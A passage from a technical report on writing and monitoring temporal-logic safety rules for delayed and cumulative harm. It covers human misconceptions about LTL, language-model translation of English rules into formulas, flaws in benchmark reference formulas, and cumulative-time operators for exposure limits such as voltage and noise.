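| 24 people reached through a research symposium on LTLf | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 students at an American university, before any lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 students on the same American course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

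The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The researchers had a higher error rate than the British students, for example, perhaps because they filled in the survey in a hurry during a conference. Still, the British students were taking a course built around LTLf, and the 2023 group had also answered 92% of an ordinary LTL questionnaire correctly, so people can evidently learn temporal logic. A single lecture did little to improve how well the American students wrote rules, although their second set of questions was harder.

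One question in the American surveys had the same form as the in-a-row noise rule: "red cannot stay on for three states in a row". Eleven answers gave G ¬X X X red. The people who wrote them seem to have thought that three X's cover three steps, but together the X's refer to a single step, three steps ahead. Applied to noise, the formula forbids any loud step from the fourth onwards and does not restrict the first three. It would stop a worker from spending one minute at the press in the afternoon, but would allow three loud steps in a row at the start of the day.

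People make some errors that are specific to finite traces. In LTLf, X p ("p at the next step") requires a next step to exist, so it is false at the last step of a trace, whatever p is. At that step, "not (p at the next step)" is therefore true and "(not p) at the next step" is false, although the two are equivalent in ordinary LTL.

The two equivalent versions of the noise rule from the start of this report therefore come apart. Consider a shift that ends after two loud steps:

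- G ¬(loud ∧ X loud ∧ X X loud) is satisfied, because there is no third loud step.
- G((loud ∧ X loud) → X X ¬loud) is violated, because it demands a third step, and a quiet one.

An unchanged formula can create a false alarm when an author moves it from one setting to the other. Using LTLf's "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step, in the second formula removes the problem. When asked whether equations of this kind still hold on finite traces, the British students were wrong about 7% of the time and the symposium group 21%.

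*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that uses the catalogue of errors to teach through multiple-choice questions. The website makes the wrong options by applying a known error to the right formula, for instance by deleting a G, so a learner's choice suggests what they have misunderstood. After five mistakes, the website explains the most likely misconception and sets more questions on it.

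By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 of the tutor's questions, 23% of them incorrectly. Errors with "always" were again the most common, at 29% of the wrong answers, which suggests the pattern extends beyond the original classrooms. The 23% error rate is not comparable with the 47% for written formulas, because choosing an answer is easier than writing one and some questions were only about traces. The paper does not measure whether the tutor's users improve.

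### Judging runs instead of formulas

In all five groups above, people made the fewest errors when they judged a single trace. A checking method can take advantage of this by never showing them a formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that starts from several candidate formulas, such as those a language model might propose. It takes two candidates and generates traces that one allows and the other forbids. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and the tool drops candidates that conflict with the user's judgements.

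For the noise rule, suppose one candidate limits loud steps in a row and another limits loud steps within any four steps. The schedule "loud, loud, quiet, loud, loud, quiet" satisfies the first and violates the second. A supervisor who knows nothing about LTL can say whether that schedule is acceptable, and the answer eliminates one of the candidates.

The LTL experiment used right and wrong answers from the misconception surveys as candidate formulas, and its participants knew essentially no LTL. In the talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) reported a median of 13 judgements with nine candidates, ten with seven and eight with three. Across LTL and two other formal languages, the method did significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas. It also helped detect cases in which every candidate was wrong. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications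 through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to learning a formula from such judgements.

This is the most encouraging of the later results, and it is consistent with how the other formats failed. With text and trees, people still had to work out which runs a rule allows, and when they drew runs, they had to find the revealing ones themselves. PICK does both, so the person only has to decide whether a particular run is acceptable.

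That remaining decision can be hard when the rule concerns harm. A trace that separates two limits on total exposure must exceed one of them. To choose between limits of 240 and 300 loud minutes, a supervisor would have to judge a schedule with more than 240 loud minutes, and the schedule doesn't show whether the worker's hearing will suffer ten years later.

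## How well language models translate sentences into temporal logic

A tool like PICK needs candidate formulas, and an obvious way to get them is to give the sentence to a language model. Two papers from 2026 report very different success rates for this kind of translation. In November, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks, and the models translated between 73% and 97% of the sentences correctly. In May, Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, reported 27.8% for a purpose-built system, the best result in their comparison.

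Both papers count a formula as correct if it is semantically equivalent to a reference formula, which the program Spot can check automatically, but they have little else in common. The general-purpose models in the NeuroNL2LTL comparison, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and scored between 7.1% and 15.4%. Neither paper tested Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on the NeuroNL2LTL requirements, so the two sets of scores can't be combined into one ranking. The gap between the scores is still useful because most of its likely causes also matter for rules about harm.

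### Translation as multiple choice

Schön and colleagues wanted a translator small enough to run on a robot, so they included the two large models only for reference. They compared their own design with small language models they had fine-tuned on the same data.

| Benchmark | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator | Best small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
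| Open APs: a robot that visits places and carries objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Unseen Patterns: coloured regions, with formula shapes absent from the training data | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% | 52.2% |
| Mine Rover: commands for a rover in an underground mine | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 83.6% |

Their translator answers questions from a fixed catalogue instead of generating text. Suppose a user tells a robot to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. Four questions determine the formula: whether the robot must visit a place, which place that is, whether it must avoid a place, and which place that is. A simple program then inserts the answers into templates to produce F street_5 and G ¬parking_lot_2, and joins the two with "and". A classifier answers all the questions in a single pass, which takes about 0.06 seconds on a laptop.

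Every output is a well-formed formula because the templates are. But the translator can only produce formulas that the catalogue covers, so its accuracy is a product:

P(correct) = P(the catalogue covers the intended formula) × P(correct | the catalogue covers it)

For Open APs, the catalogue covers 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so the first factor is 99.4%. No template in the catalogue expresses "no more than two loud steps in a row", so for that sentence the factor is zero and the translator returns the wrong formula. If the translator recognises no pattern, it returns "true", which every trace satisfies. Schön and colleagues describe this choice as arbitrary, and "true" is never the intended formula in their benchmarks. The choice would matter in a real system, because a monitor for "true" never raises an alarm.

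No catalogue can list every way of nesting one pattern inside another, so the second design, used for Unseen Patterns, builds the formula from the outside in. On each pass, the classifier chooses a symbol for every open position. Suppose that each time the robot is at street 5, it must avoid parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. The passes then go as follows.

| Pass | Formula so far |
|---|---|
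| 1 | G ? |
| 2 | G(? → ?) |
| 3 | G(street_5 → (? U ?)) |
| 4 | G(street_5 → (¬? U house_4)) |
| 5 | G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)) |

The output is again well formed, but later passes cannot correct earlier mistakes, so if the first pass picks F instead of G, the whole formula is wrong. When Schön and colleagues trained this version only on the benchmark's 4,680 training sentences, it scored 44.1%, and in the run they examined, 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. Adding about 23,000 generated sentences with more varied structures raised the score to 66.3%.

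### Ruling out ungrammatical formulas

An ordinary language model writes a formula one token (a symbol or fragment of text) at a time, and nothing stops it from leaving a bracket open. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this. After each token, a parser works out which tokens could legally come next, and the program sets the probability of all the others to zero. If z_v is the model's score for token v and V_t is the set of legal tokens at step t, the probabilities become

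p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_{u ∈ V_t} exp(z_u) for v in V_t, and 0 otherwise.

English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, apply the same mask during training, so the model only has to learn to choose between legal tokens. At any point, between 1 and 20 of the 32,182 tokens in the vocabulary are legal. A separate model first replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with numbered placeholders, so the translator receives "go to prop_1, then prop_2" whatever the places are called.

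| Dataset | Sentences | Distinct formulas | Accuracy after training on all three datasets | Accuracy after training on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 2,130 | 39 | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| GLTL | 11,153 | 188 | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Navi | 7,079 | 142 | 99.1% | 21.2% |

Repetition explains much of the near-perfect column, since a dataset with 39 distinct formulas mostly tests whether a model can recognise which of the 39 it needs. The last column is harder to interpret because accuracy in those runs also fell to between 48% and 73% on the datasets that the model had trained on, so unfamiliar sentences cannot explain the whole drop. Leaving the dataset out of training made almost no difference for CW and clearly reduced accuracy only for Navi.

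### An intermediate language and a checker

NeuroNL2LTL also constrains its grammar, but it writes in an intermediate language rather than directly in LTL. In that language, G(loud → muffs) becomes "always, if loud, then muffs". The system works in four steps.

1. A language model with 3 billion parameters reads the requirement, the name of the domain and a definition of each proposition, such as "p: lane departure detected". It then writes a sentence in the intermediate language.
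2. A parser converts that sentence into LTL by fixed rules.
3. Spot checks that the formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it, and non-trivial, meaning that at least one trace violates it.
4. If the parser or Spot finds a fault, a repair module tries small edits. If those fail too, the system returns nothing.

The checker also helps to train the model. For each requirement the model writes several candidates s, and each receives a reward

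R(s) = α·[s parses] + β·[the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial] − γ·(repair cost of s)

where a square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and α, β and γ are weights. Training makes the candidates with higher rewards more likely.

Without this stage, accuracy falls from 27.8% to 18.2%. Quansah and Bonnah's table shows a larger drop, to 16.7%, when the model writes LTL directly instead of using the intermediate language, although they say this stage contributes the most of any component.

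The reward never compares the formula with the requirement, so a model that answered "eventually, loud" to everything would earn the maximum reward. An earlier training stage on about 180,000 sentence pairs keeps the model from doing this. For signal temporal logic, *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains four separate reward models to score a formula's propositions, meaning, brevity and symbols. Spot's checks are reliable but cover only two properties, whereas a learned reward model can assess meaning, though it may be wrong.

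### Well formed, satisfiable and wrong

NeuroNL2LTL's outputs were syntactically correct 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. Five possible outputs for "wear ear muffs whenever it is loud" show how an output can be syntactically correct and still have the wrong meaning.

| Output | Parses? | Satisfiable? | Non-trivial? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(loud → | no | – | – | no |
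| G(loud ∧ ¬loud) | yes | no | – | no |
| G(loud → loud) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (G loud) → muffs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G(loud → muffs) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The fourth formula requires earmuffs only if the noise never stops, and even then only at the first step. One quiet minute at any time satisfies it, so a worker could spend the rest of the day at the press without earmuffs. Checking the formula alone can't reveal the mistake, because it would be the correct translation of some other sentence.

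Quansah and Bonnah sorted their system's errors in the same way. Of the wrong outputs, 8.7% did not parse, 12.3% were unsatisfiable and 7.4% were trivial. The other 71.6% passed every check. One table in the paper implies that the checks reject about 14% of outputs, but another implies about 20%. With either figure, only about a third of the formulas that passed were correct, so passing the checks is weak evidence that a rule means what its author intended.

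In a sample of 100 undetected errors examined by hand, the model had put an operator in the wrong place in 41, as in the fourth row above, and had confused similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until", in 28. Both kinds of error also appear in the catalogue of human misconceptions.

Checking several rules together can reveal a little more. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) gave their translator three rules: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. It mistranslated the second as "there are no requests". This contradicts the third rule, so a consistency checker reported the contradiction and named the two formulas responsible. But the three English rules already contradict one another, so the checker would have reported a contradiction even if the translation had been correct. Someone had to read the checker's explanation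 to notice the mistranslation. The checker also misses any mistranslated rule that is consistent with the others.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Some of the spread reflects how varied the formulas are. A Mine Rover command combines up to three rules from eleven families, and each family has a fixed set of templates. The NeuroNL2LTL requirements come from thirteen domains, including aerospace and medical devices, and their formulas have up to 22 levels of nesting. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested how complexity affects five language models, using 897 randomly generated formulas. Accuracy fell as formulas grew longer and more deeply nested, and it fell most steeply with the size of the automaton needed to recognise the allowed traces. The length of the English sentence made little difference.

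Accuracy also depends on who supplies the propositions. Schön and colleagues gave every model a list of candidate propositions with the instruction, so the model only had to pick from the list. In NeuroNL2LTL, the model has to match the wording of a requirement to definitions of abstract letters. The older general-purpose models failed mainly at this step, often by using propositions that the definitions did not contain. Without the definitions, NeuroNL2LTL's own score drops to 19.3%. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, had already warned that near-perfect scores on older benchmarks do not measure how well a model connects propositions to a new setting.

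Bayat and colleagues saw the same effect within one study. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 67.7% of sentences about abstract propositions such as "prop_1", but only 48.4% after they rewrote the sentences as instructions about coloured regions. Opus 5.5 scored 74.0% on Unseen Patterns, which uses these coloured-region sentences. Some of the increase from 48.4% probably reflects progress between the two versions of the model, but the scores are not directly comparable because Schön and colleagues tested on a subset of the sentences and provided the list of propositions.

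Few of these sentences were written by people who wanted a system to do what the sentence describes. Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas, turned them into stilted English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. People then reviewed each paraphrase that none of the tested models could translate. They rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points, so many of the apparent translation errors were paraphrasing errors. This procedure can only raise scores, because nobody reviewed a paraphrase if at least one model's translation had been marked correct.

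Random formulas also produce instructions that nobody would give, such as telling a robot that whenever it is in the green region, it must always stay in the yellow one. A language model also worded the Mine Rover commands in the table. Schön and colleagues note that human-written instructions are scarce and want to collect more. Without them, a score of 97% is weak evidence of how well a model would translate a note from a nurse or a foreman.

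### When the reference formula is the problem

Automatic scoring treats the reference formula as the correct meaning of the sentence. The best-studied test of this assumption is a set of 36 hard sentences that Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) published with *nl2spec*, an early interactive translator. Experts supplied the formulas, and at least nine of the sentences are ambiguous. In one, whenever a holds, b must hold "in the next two steps". The expert meant now or at the next step, G(a → (b ∨ X b)), but the tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. If b is "relief arrives", the tool's formula would count prompt relief as a violation unless relief were also present two steps later.

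LTLGuard uses language models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. For each new sentence, it looks up similar sentences in a store of solved examples and adds them to the prompt. It translated 27 of the 36 hard sentences correctly, but 15 of them had a near-duplicate in the store. When Andresel and colleagues removed the near-duplicates, the score fell to 18 of 36, or 50.0%. Giving credit for other plausible readings raised it to 23 of 36, or 63.9%, so more than a quarter of the apparent errors were defensible, much like the human answers that were right under another reading.

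The stored examples also affect how the model interprets ambiguous sentences. The sentence "whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could refer to times when both a and b are false or when at least one is. If a is "the guard rail is up", b is "the worker wears muffs" and c is "the press stops", the first reading lets the press keep running when only one protection is missing. LTLGuard used whichever reading its stored example had, and its translation changed when Andresel and colleagues changed the example. Whoever chooses the examples therefore decides how ambiguous safety rules are interpreted, perhaps without realising it.

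Andresel and colleagues could not work out what one of the 36 sentences meant, even with the reference formula, and no version of their system reproduced that formula. The sentence says that "a must always hold" and continues, in broken English, that if something exceeds, "it allow two timestamps to recover". The reference formula is ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a), which simplifies to F(a ∧ X a) and means that at some point a holds twice in a row. It is also the reference formula for another sentence in the set, "not a holds at most two timestamps".

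If a means "quiet", the second sentence becomes "it is loud for at most two steps", the noise rule from the start of this report. The reference formula expresses neither a limit on loud steps in a row nor a limit on their total. Two quiet steps followed by endless noise satisfy it, while a schedule that alternates loud and quiet steps violates it, even though the in-a-row limit allows that schedule. A translator that returned the correct formula for the in-a-row limit would be marked wrong.

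Benchmarks also differ in the formulas they give for similar sentences. Three of the sources above give a formula for some version of "after this, never that". The third column shows each formula applied to the rule "after an allergic reaction, never give the drug again".

| Sentence | Reference formula | Applied to the drug rule | Doses it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" (Bayat and colleagues) | prop_1 → G prop_2 | reaction → G ¬drug | any number, unless the reaction is at the very first step |
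| "After p, always q" (Andresel and colleagues) | G(p → G q) | G(reaction → G ¬drug) | none from the step of the reaction onwards |
| "Once a happened, b won't happen again" (Cosler and colleagues) | G(a → X G ¬b) | G(reaction → X G ¬drug) | one at the same step as the reaction, none later |

The first formula lacks the outer "always" (G), which is also the error people make most often. Bayat and colleagues use this formula as a worked example in their prompt, so models that learn from the prompt learn to omit the "always". This is consistent with how they generate sentences, because a random formula without an outer G constrains only the first step. But a model can then do well on this benchmark by routinely omitting the "always", which would be dangerous in a hospital.

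### Requirements from real documents

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) avoided several of these problems by working on a small scale. They took 15 requirements from real software documents, had six language models translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They accepted any formula that captured the requirement, even if it differed from their own. The models had to invent their own propositions. On a single attempt, the success rate ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

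These averages hide a pattern that matters for safety rules. Five requirements had success rates of 97% or more on a first attempt, while one managed only 17%. That one says that an operator may override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer was

G((automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override_permitted)

This formula permits the override in normal circumstances but imposes no constraint in special circumstances, when the left side of the arrow is false. Many safety rules have the same form. "The press may run except when someone is in the hall" should become G(person → ¬run), but the mistaken pattern gives G(¬person → may_run), which a press does not violate by running while someone is in the hall. Even with five attempts per model, only two of the six models produced a correct formula for the override requirement.

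Newcomb and Ochoa also found that 29 formulas contained a badly formed proposition, such as one that combined several behaviours. Some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions, so the logic allowed both to be true at once. A monitor with separate propositions for "loud" and "quiet" would have the same weakness.

### Ten rules at once

An agent usually has to follow several rules. If a model translates each rule correctly with a probability of 97.2%, its best score above, and the errors are independent, the probability that it translates ten rules all correctly is about 75% (0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). That probability falls to 39% if the accuracy per rule is 91.0%, and to 5% if it is 74.0%.

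Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but unrealistic. A model that misreads "except when" will probably do so in every rule that contains the phrase, which concentrates the errors in fewer sets of rules. However the errors are related, the chance that all ten rules in a set are correct lies between 72% (if no two errors ever occur together) and 97.2% (if they always do). In the latter case, all ten rules are wrong in the remaining 2.8% of sets.

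A translator can reduce this risk by declining to answer. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Open APs sentences, describes a translator that asks the user for help when it is uncertain. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that works with any translator. A language model turns the formula back into English, and the filter measures how poorly the result matches the original sentence. It also measures how much repeated translations of the same sentence disagree. The filter averages the two measures into a score and accepts the formula only if the score is below a threshold.

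The threshold comes from n sentences with known reference formulas. Wang and colleagues choose the highest threshold for which

(number of wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 sentences and α = 5%, the filter may accept at most nine wrong formulas. For new sentences of the same kind, the chance that a formula is both accepted and wrong is then provably at most α on average.

The filter can accept more formulas when its score better separates right ones from wrong ones. For a translator that errs on 26% of sentences, a filter with a 5% budget would accept 79% of the translations if the score were perfect, but only 19% if it were useless. Even with a perfect score, about one in 16 accepted formulas would be wrong. In tests on signal temporal logic with GPT-5.2, each warning sign alone scored about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the real filter is well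 short of ideal. With a fine-tuned model for a spatial logic, each scored about 0.87.

The guarantee also depends on the reference formulas being correct. If the calibration set wrongly labels "reaction → G ¬drug" as correct, the filter counts that formula as safe to accept. Checking whether repeated translations agree does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Delayed and cumulative harm in the benchmarks

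None of these benchmarks sets out to test rules about delayed or cumulative harm. The closest is the blasting procedure in Mine Rover, where a command might tell the rover to place a charge and get out of the blast zone within 60 seconds. The harm comes some time after the action that makes it likely, so this is a real delayed-harm rule. Its reference formula includes

G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone))

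or, in words, whenever the rover places a charge, it leaves the blast zone before the deadline passes. But the formula doesn't require the rover to stay out. A rover that leaves after 20 seconds, returns after 40 to photograph the vein and is still there when the charge goes off satisfies it. A person who says "get out of the blast zone" surely means "and don't go back in". A more direct rule would forbid the rover from being in the zone at the moment of the explosion, but the benchmark's 36 propositions do not include the explosion. A model can therefore score full marks on this command and still produce a rule that permits the harm.

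One of the gas rules in the same benchmark requires that whenever the rover detects gas, it eventually goes to the exit and reports. As with "the worker eventually gets a break", no monitor can ever report a violation. The template's author chose the operator here, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, found that language models also tend to default to F ("eventually") when an industrial requirement leaves its timing unstated. This default is especially bad for delayed harm because it turns "Treat the patient after a reaction" into a formula that no delay, however long, can violate.

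There is even less on cumulative harm. Mine Rover has no rule about how long the rover, or anyone else, may spend in gas. The two muddled "two timestamps" sentences come closest to an exposure limit in the benchmarks whose rules the papers describe. The 218,871 requirements behind NeuroNL2LTL may well include exposure limits, since they cover medical devices, but Quansah and Bonnah report no separate results for such limits.

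Such rules may well be difficult to translate. To enforce a limit of n loud steps in total, an automaton has to count to n, and automaton size was the strongest predictor of failure in Bayat and colleagues' tests. Their formulas were random, though, and a model might find a long but repetitive formula easier than a short but complicated one. The level-by-level translator stops at 16 levels, so it cannot translate a limit of 15 or more loud steps in a row, which needs more than 16 levels because each step ahead requires another X.

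The catalogue method looks more promising here. An expert could write the formula for "at most n loud steps in any m" once, check it carefully, and add it as a template. The translator would then only have to recognise the pattern, distinguish it from the templates for steps in a row and steps in total, and read off n and m. But the sentence "not for too long" contains neither the numbers nor any clue about which template to use.

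## Rules that limit total exposure

Engineers sometimes specify every number in an exposure limit. For example, IEEE Standard 1547-2018, an American technical standard, limits how long solar panels, batteries and other small power sources may push up the voltage of the grid around them. The voltages below are multiples of the normal peak.

| Voltage | Most time allowed in any one minute |
|---|---|
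| above 2.0 | none |
| above 1.7 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| above 1.4 | 3 milliseconds |
| above 1.3 | 16 milliseconds |

The rule allows sixteen spikes to 1.8 within a minute, each lasting 0.1 milliseconds, however they are spaced, but a seventeenth breaks it. In terms of the noise example, the rule limits total exposure within a sliding window.

### An operator that adds up time

To write such rules, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add one operator to STL. Their logic, CT-STL, works on signals sampled at regular steps. The formula C^τ[a, b] φ is true at step t if φ holds in at least τ of the steps from t + a to t + b:

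Σ_{i=a..b} [φ holds at step t + i] ≥ τ

where a square bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The operator sets a minimum, so a maximum has to go in backwards. "At most 2 loud steps in any 5" becomes "at least 3 quiet steps in any 5", or G C³[0, 4] quiet. With samples every 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 samples, and the limit at 1.7 becomes

G C^599,984[0, 599,999] (v < 1.7)

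These numbers are easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues write the window as [0, 600000], which contains 600,001 samples and so lets a seventeenth sample exceed the limit. The version printed with their experiment has 60,000 instead of 600,000, which shortens the window to six seconds and would permit about ten times as much overvoltage per minute. Their results fit a full minute, so this is probably a misprint, but a monitor built from that version would enforce the six-second window.

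The definition above gives a yes-or-no verdict. CT-STL also has a robustness score, which is the τ-th largest margin in the window. For example, if at least three steps in five must be no louder than 90 decibels, the score is the third-largest of the five margins.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in decibels | 84 | 93 | 88 | 97 | 86 |
| Margin below 90 | 6 | −3 | 2 | −7 | 4 |

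The third-largest margin is 2, so the score is 2. If every reading changed by less than 2 decibels, three steps would still be quiet enough. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general, but their worked example contains an error. They give the fourth-largest of 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4 as 4, when it is 3.

The score measures a margin in decibels, which can mislead when the rule is about time. A worker who has used up both loud steps and spends the other three at 70 decibels gets a score of 20. A worker who spends all five steps at 89 decibels has used neither loud step but gets a score of 1. The score also ignores how loud the two loud steps were. An agent trained to maximise the score would have no reason to save exposure for later.

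Other extensions of STL compute the score by adding up values over time. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015) average the score over time in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, so an airbag with a 10-millisecond deadline scores better the sooner it opens. This helps software search for design faults, but it doesn't set a limit on total time.

### Monitoring a total as the signal arrives

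Part of the window usually still lies in the future. The monitor fills in the missing samples twice, once with the lowest values the signal could take and once with the highest, to get a range for the final score. If the whole range is negative, the run has broken the rule, and if the whole range is positive, the run is certain to satisfy it. Otherwise the verdict is undecided, like the "?" of an LTL monitor.

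Sorting 600,000 values again at each new sample would be far too slow. The algorithm instead keeps two heaps, which are data structures that give quick access to their smallest or largest element. The first heap holds the τ largest margins in the window, so its smallest element is the score. The second holds the rest. In the noise example, the first heap contains 6, 4 and 2, and the second contains −3 and −7. Suppose the noise at the sixth step is 95 decibels, a margin of −5. The 6 from step 1 leaves the window, and the −5 goes into the second heap. The first heap is now one value short, so the −3 moves into it. The score becomes −3, which is consistent with three loud steps in five (steps 2, 4 and 6). For a window of w samples, each update takes time proportional to log τ + log(w − τ). The algorithm saves work by marking expired values and deleting them only when they reach the top of their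 heap.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated microgrid with two power sources, two transformers and a load. In one run they caused two short circuits in the first 0.07 seconds. The monitor detected a violation of the 1.4 limit at 0.072 seconds and of the 1.7 limit at 0.0754 seconds. In a run without short circuits, it could not confirm until near the end of the minute that the signal had complied with the limits, because a few bad samples would have been enough to cause a violation.

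They then simulated 100 one-minute runs and stopped each as soon as the verdict was certain. Without early stopping, the simulations took 5,370 seconds.

| Limit monitored | Runs stopped early | Simulation time (s) | Monitoring time, two heaps (s) | Monitoring time, simple method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never above 2.0 | 90 | 2,916 | 11 | 13,200 |
| above 1.7 | 98 | 3,620 | 129 | 15,400 |
| above 1.4 | 99 | 3,699 | 132 | 15,700 |
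| above 1.3 | 99 | 5,325 | 198 | 27,300 |
| all four | 92 | 2,975 | 200 | 58,600 |

For all four limits together, early stopping saved 41% of the time, even after counting the monitor's own running time. For the 1.3 limit alone, the monitor took more time than it saved. It stopped 99 of those runs early but saved only 45 seconds in total, so most of the stops must have come near the end of the minute.

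The second study concerns an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Over 24 hours, glucose had to be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time, above 180 mg/dL for less than 25%, and between the two for at least 70%. In one simulated day, the patient had three spells above 180, lasting 170, 130 and 80 minutes. No single spell came close to the 25% limit, which is 360 minutes, and the first two totaled only 300. The third brought the total to 380, and the monitor reported the violation during that spell, at about 20:55.

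Chen and colleagues again ran 100 simulations. For the three limits together, stopping early saved about 1.5 seconds of simulation but monitoring took 92 seconds, so it failed to speed up the simulations. For a real patient, monitoring would take under a second of computing per day, which is negligible. A more serious limitation is that the monitor reports the violation only once it is certain. After the second spell, a patient would want to know that 60 minutes of the day's allowance were left, and neither the verdict nor the score includes that number.

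A formula can also be easy to monitor but hard to act on. In another of the paper's examples, a battery must keep charging until a moment after which the voltage will stay below 1.1 for at least 50 minutes of the following hour. A monitor can check this afterwards, but the battery's controller would have to predict the next hour to know when it may stop charging.

**Weights.** The glucose rule treats readings of 181 and 400 as equally bad. The voltage standard sets a separate allowance for each level, but that is still not equivalent to the weighted sum in the workplace noise rule. Suppose a worker spends four hours at 90 decibels, two at 95, one at 100 and one at 105. That is eight hours at 90 or more, four at 95 or more, two at 100 or more and one at 105. Each of these totals is within the legal time for its level, but the fractions of the legal time used at each level add up to 2.5 times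 the legal dose.

The logic in Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, allows weighted sums directly. With one-hour steps, the noise rule for a shift says that the following must never happen:

1·#(90 dB) + 2·#(95 dB) + 4·#(100 dB) + 8·#(105 dB) ≥ 9

where # is the number of steps so far at that level. Each weight is eight hours divided by the time allowed at that level.

### Could ordinary temporal logic already do this?

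Chen and colleagues state that STL cannot express cumulative time, and that they know of no other temporal logic that can. Their example compares a signal that is positive for 10 of 20 time units with one that is positive for 15. They say no STL formula is guaranteed to distinguish the two.

In discrete time, which is the only setting in which they define CT-STL, this is false. Take "at most 2 loud steps in any 5" and number the steps of the window 0 to 4. Three loud steps can fall in ten ways: 012, 013, 014, 023, 024, 034, 123, 124, 134 and 234. An LTL formula can forbid each of them:

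G ¬[(loud ∧ X loud ∧ X X loud) ∨ (loud ∧ X loud ∧ X X X loud) ∨ … ]

with one bracket for each triple. (On infinite traces the last four are unnecessary, because G starts a new window at every step, and 123 in one window is 012 in the next.) STL can do the same, since an interval such as [3, 3] refers to a single step. Any C formula over a finite window translates in this way.

A monitor for the rule is also small, because it only needs to store which of the last four steps were loud. If the run has not broken the rule, at most two of those steps were loud, which leaves 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 possible patterns. Eleven safe states and one "broken" state are therefore enough.

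The benefit of the new operator is shorter rules. Without it, an author who wants to allow at most n loud steps in any window of m has to list every set of n + 1 steps in the window and forbid the steps in each set from all being loud.

| Rule | Sets of steps to forbid |
|---|---|
| at most 2 in any 5 | 10 |
| at most 2 in any 10 | 120 |
| at most 5 in any 10 | 210 |
| at most 10 in any 20 | 167,960 |
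| at most 16 in any 600,000 (the 1.7 limit) | about 5 × 10⁸³ |

If n stays fixed, the number grows roughly as m to the power n + 1. If n is a fixed share of the window, such as half, it grows exponentially. An author can write a much shorter rule by naming intermediate formulas. For example, "at least j loud steps in the next i" holds if this step is loud and at least j − 1 of the next i − 1 are, or if at least j of the next i − 1 are. This takes about n × m definitions, or roughly ten million for the 1.7 limit. A program could generate that many, but they would be too many for a person to read.

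Laroussinie and colleagues prove that every formula of their counting logic has an equivalent in LTL, and that some of these equivalents are unavoidably large. An LTL formula that requires k events in a stretch without some other event must nest operators at least k − 1 deep. The counting formula contains k as a written number, which takes only six digits when k is 600,000.

The claim is stronger in continuous time, where there is no finite list of steps. Ho and Madnani (2024) note in *When Do You Start Counting?* that Metric Interval Temporal Logic, on which STL builds, cannot express "at most k context switches in every M time units". This result gives the claim some support, although it concerns the number of events and the voltage rule concerns duration.

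Other temporal logics had totals long before CT-STL. Duration Calculus includes a term for the time that a condition has held. Its standard example is a gas burner. As *Towards Approximate Model Checking DC and PDC Specifications* (2012) explains, a fan clears away small leaks, but frequent leaks can build up until the gas ignites. So in any period of a minute or more, gas may leak for at most a twentieth of the time. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) gives the formula, in which ℓ is the length of the period in seconds:

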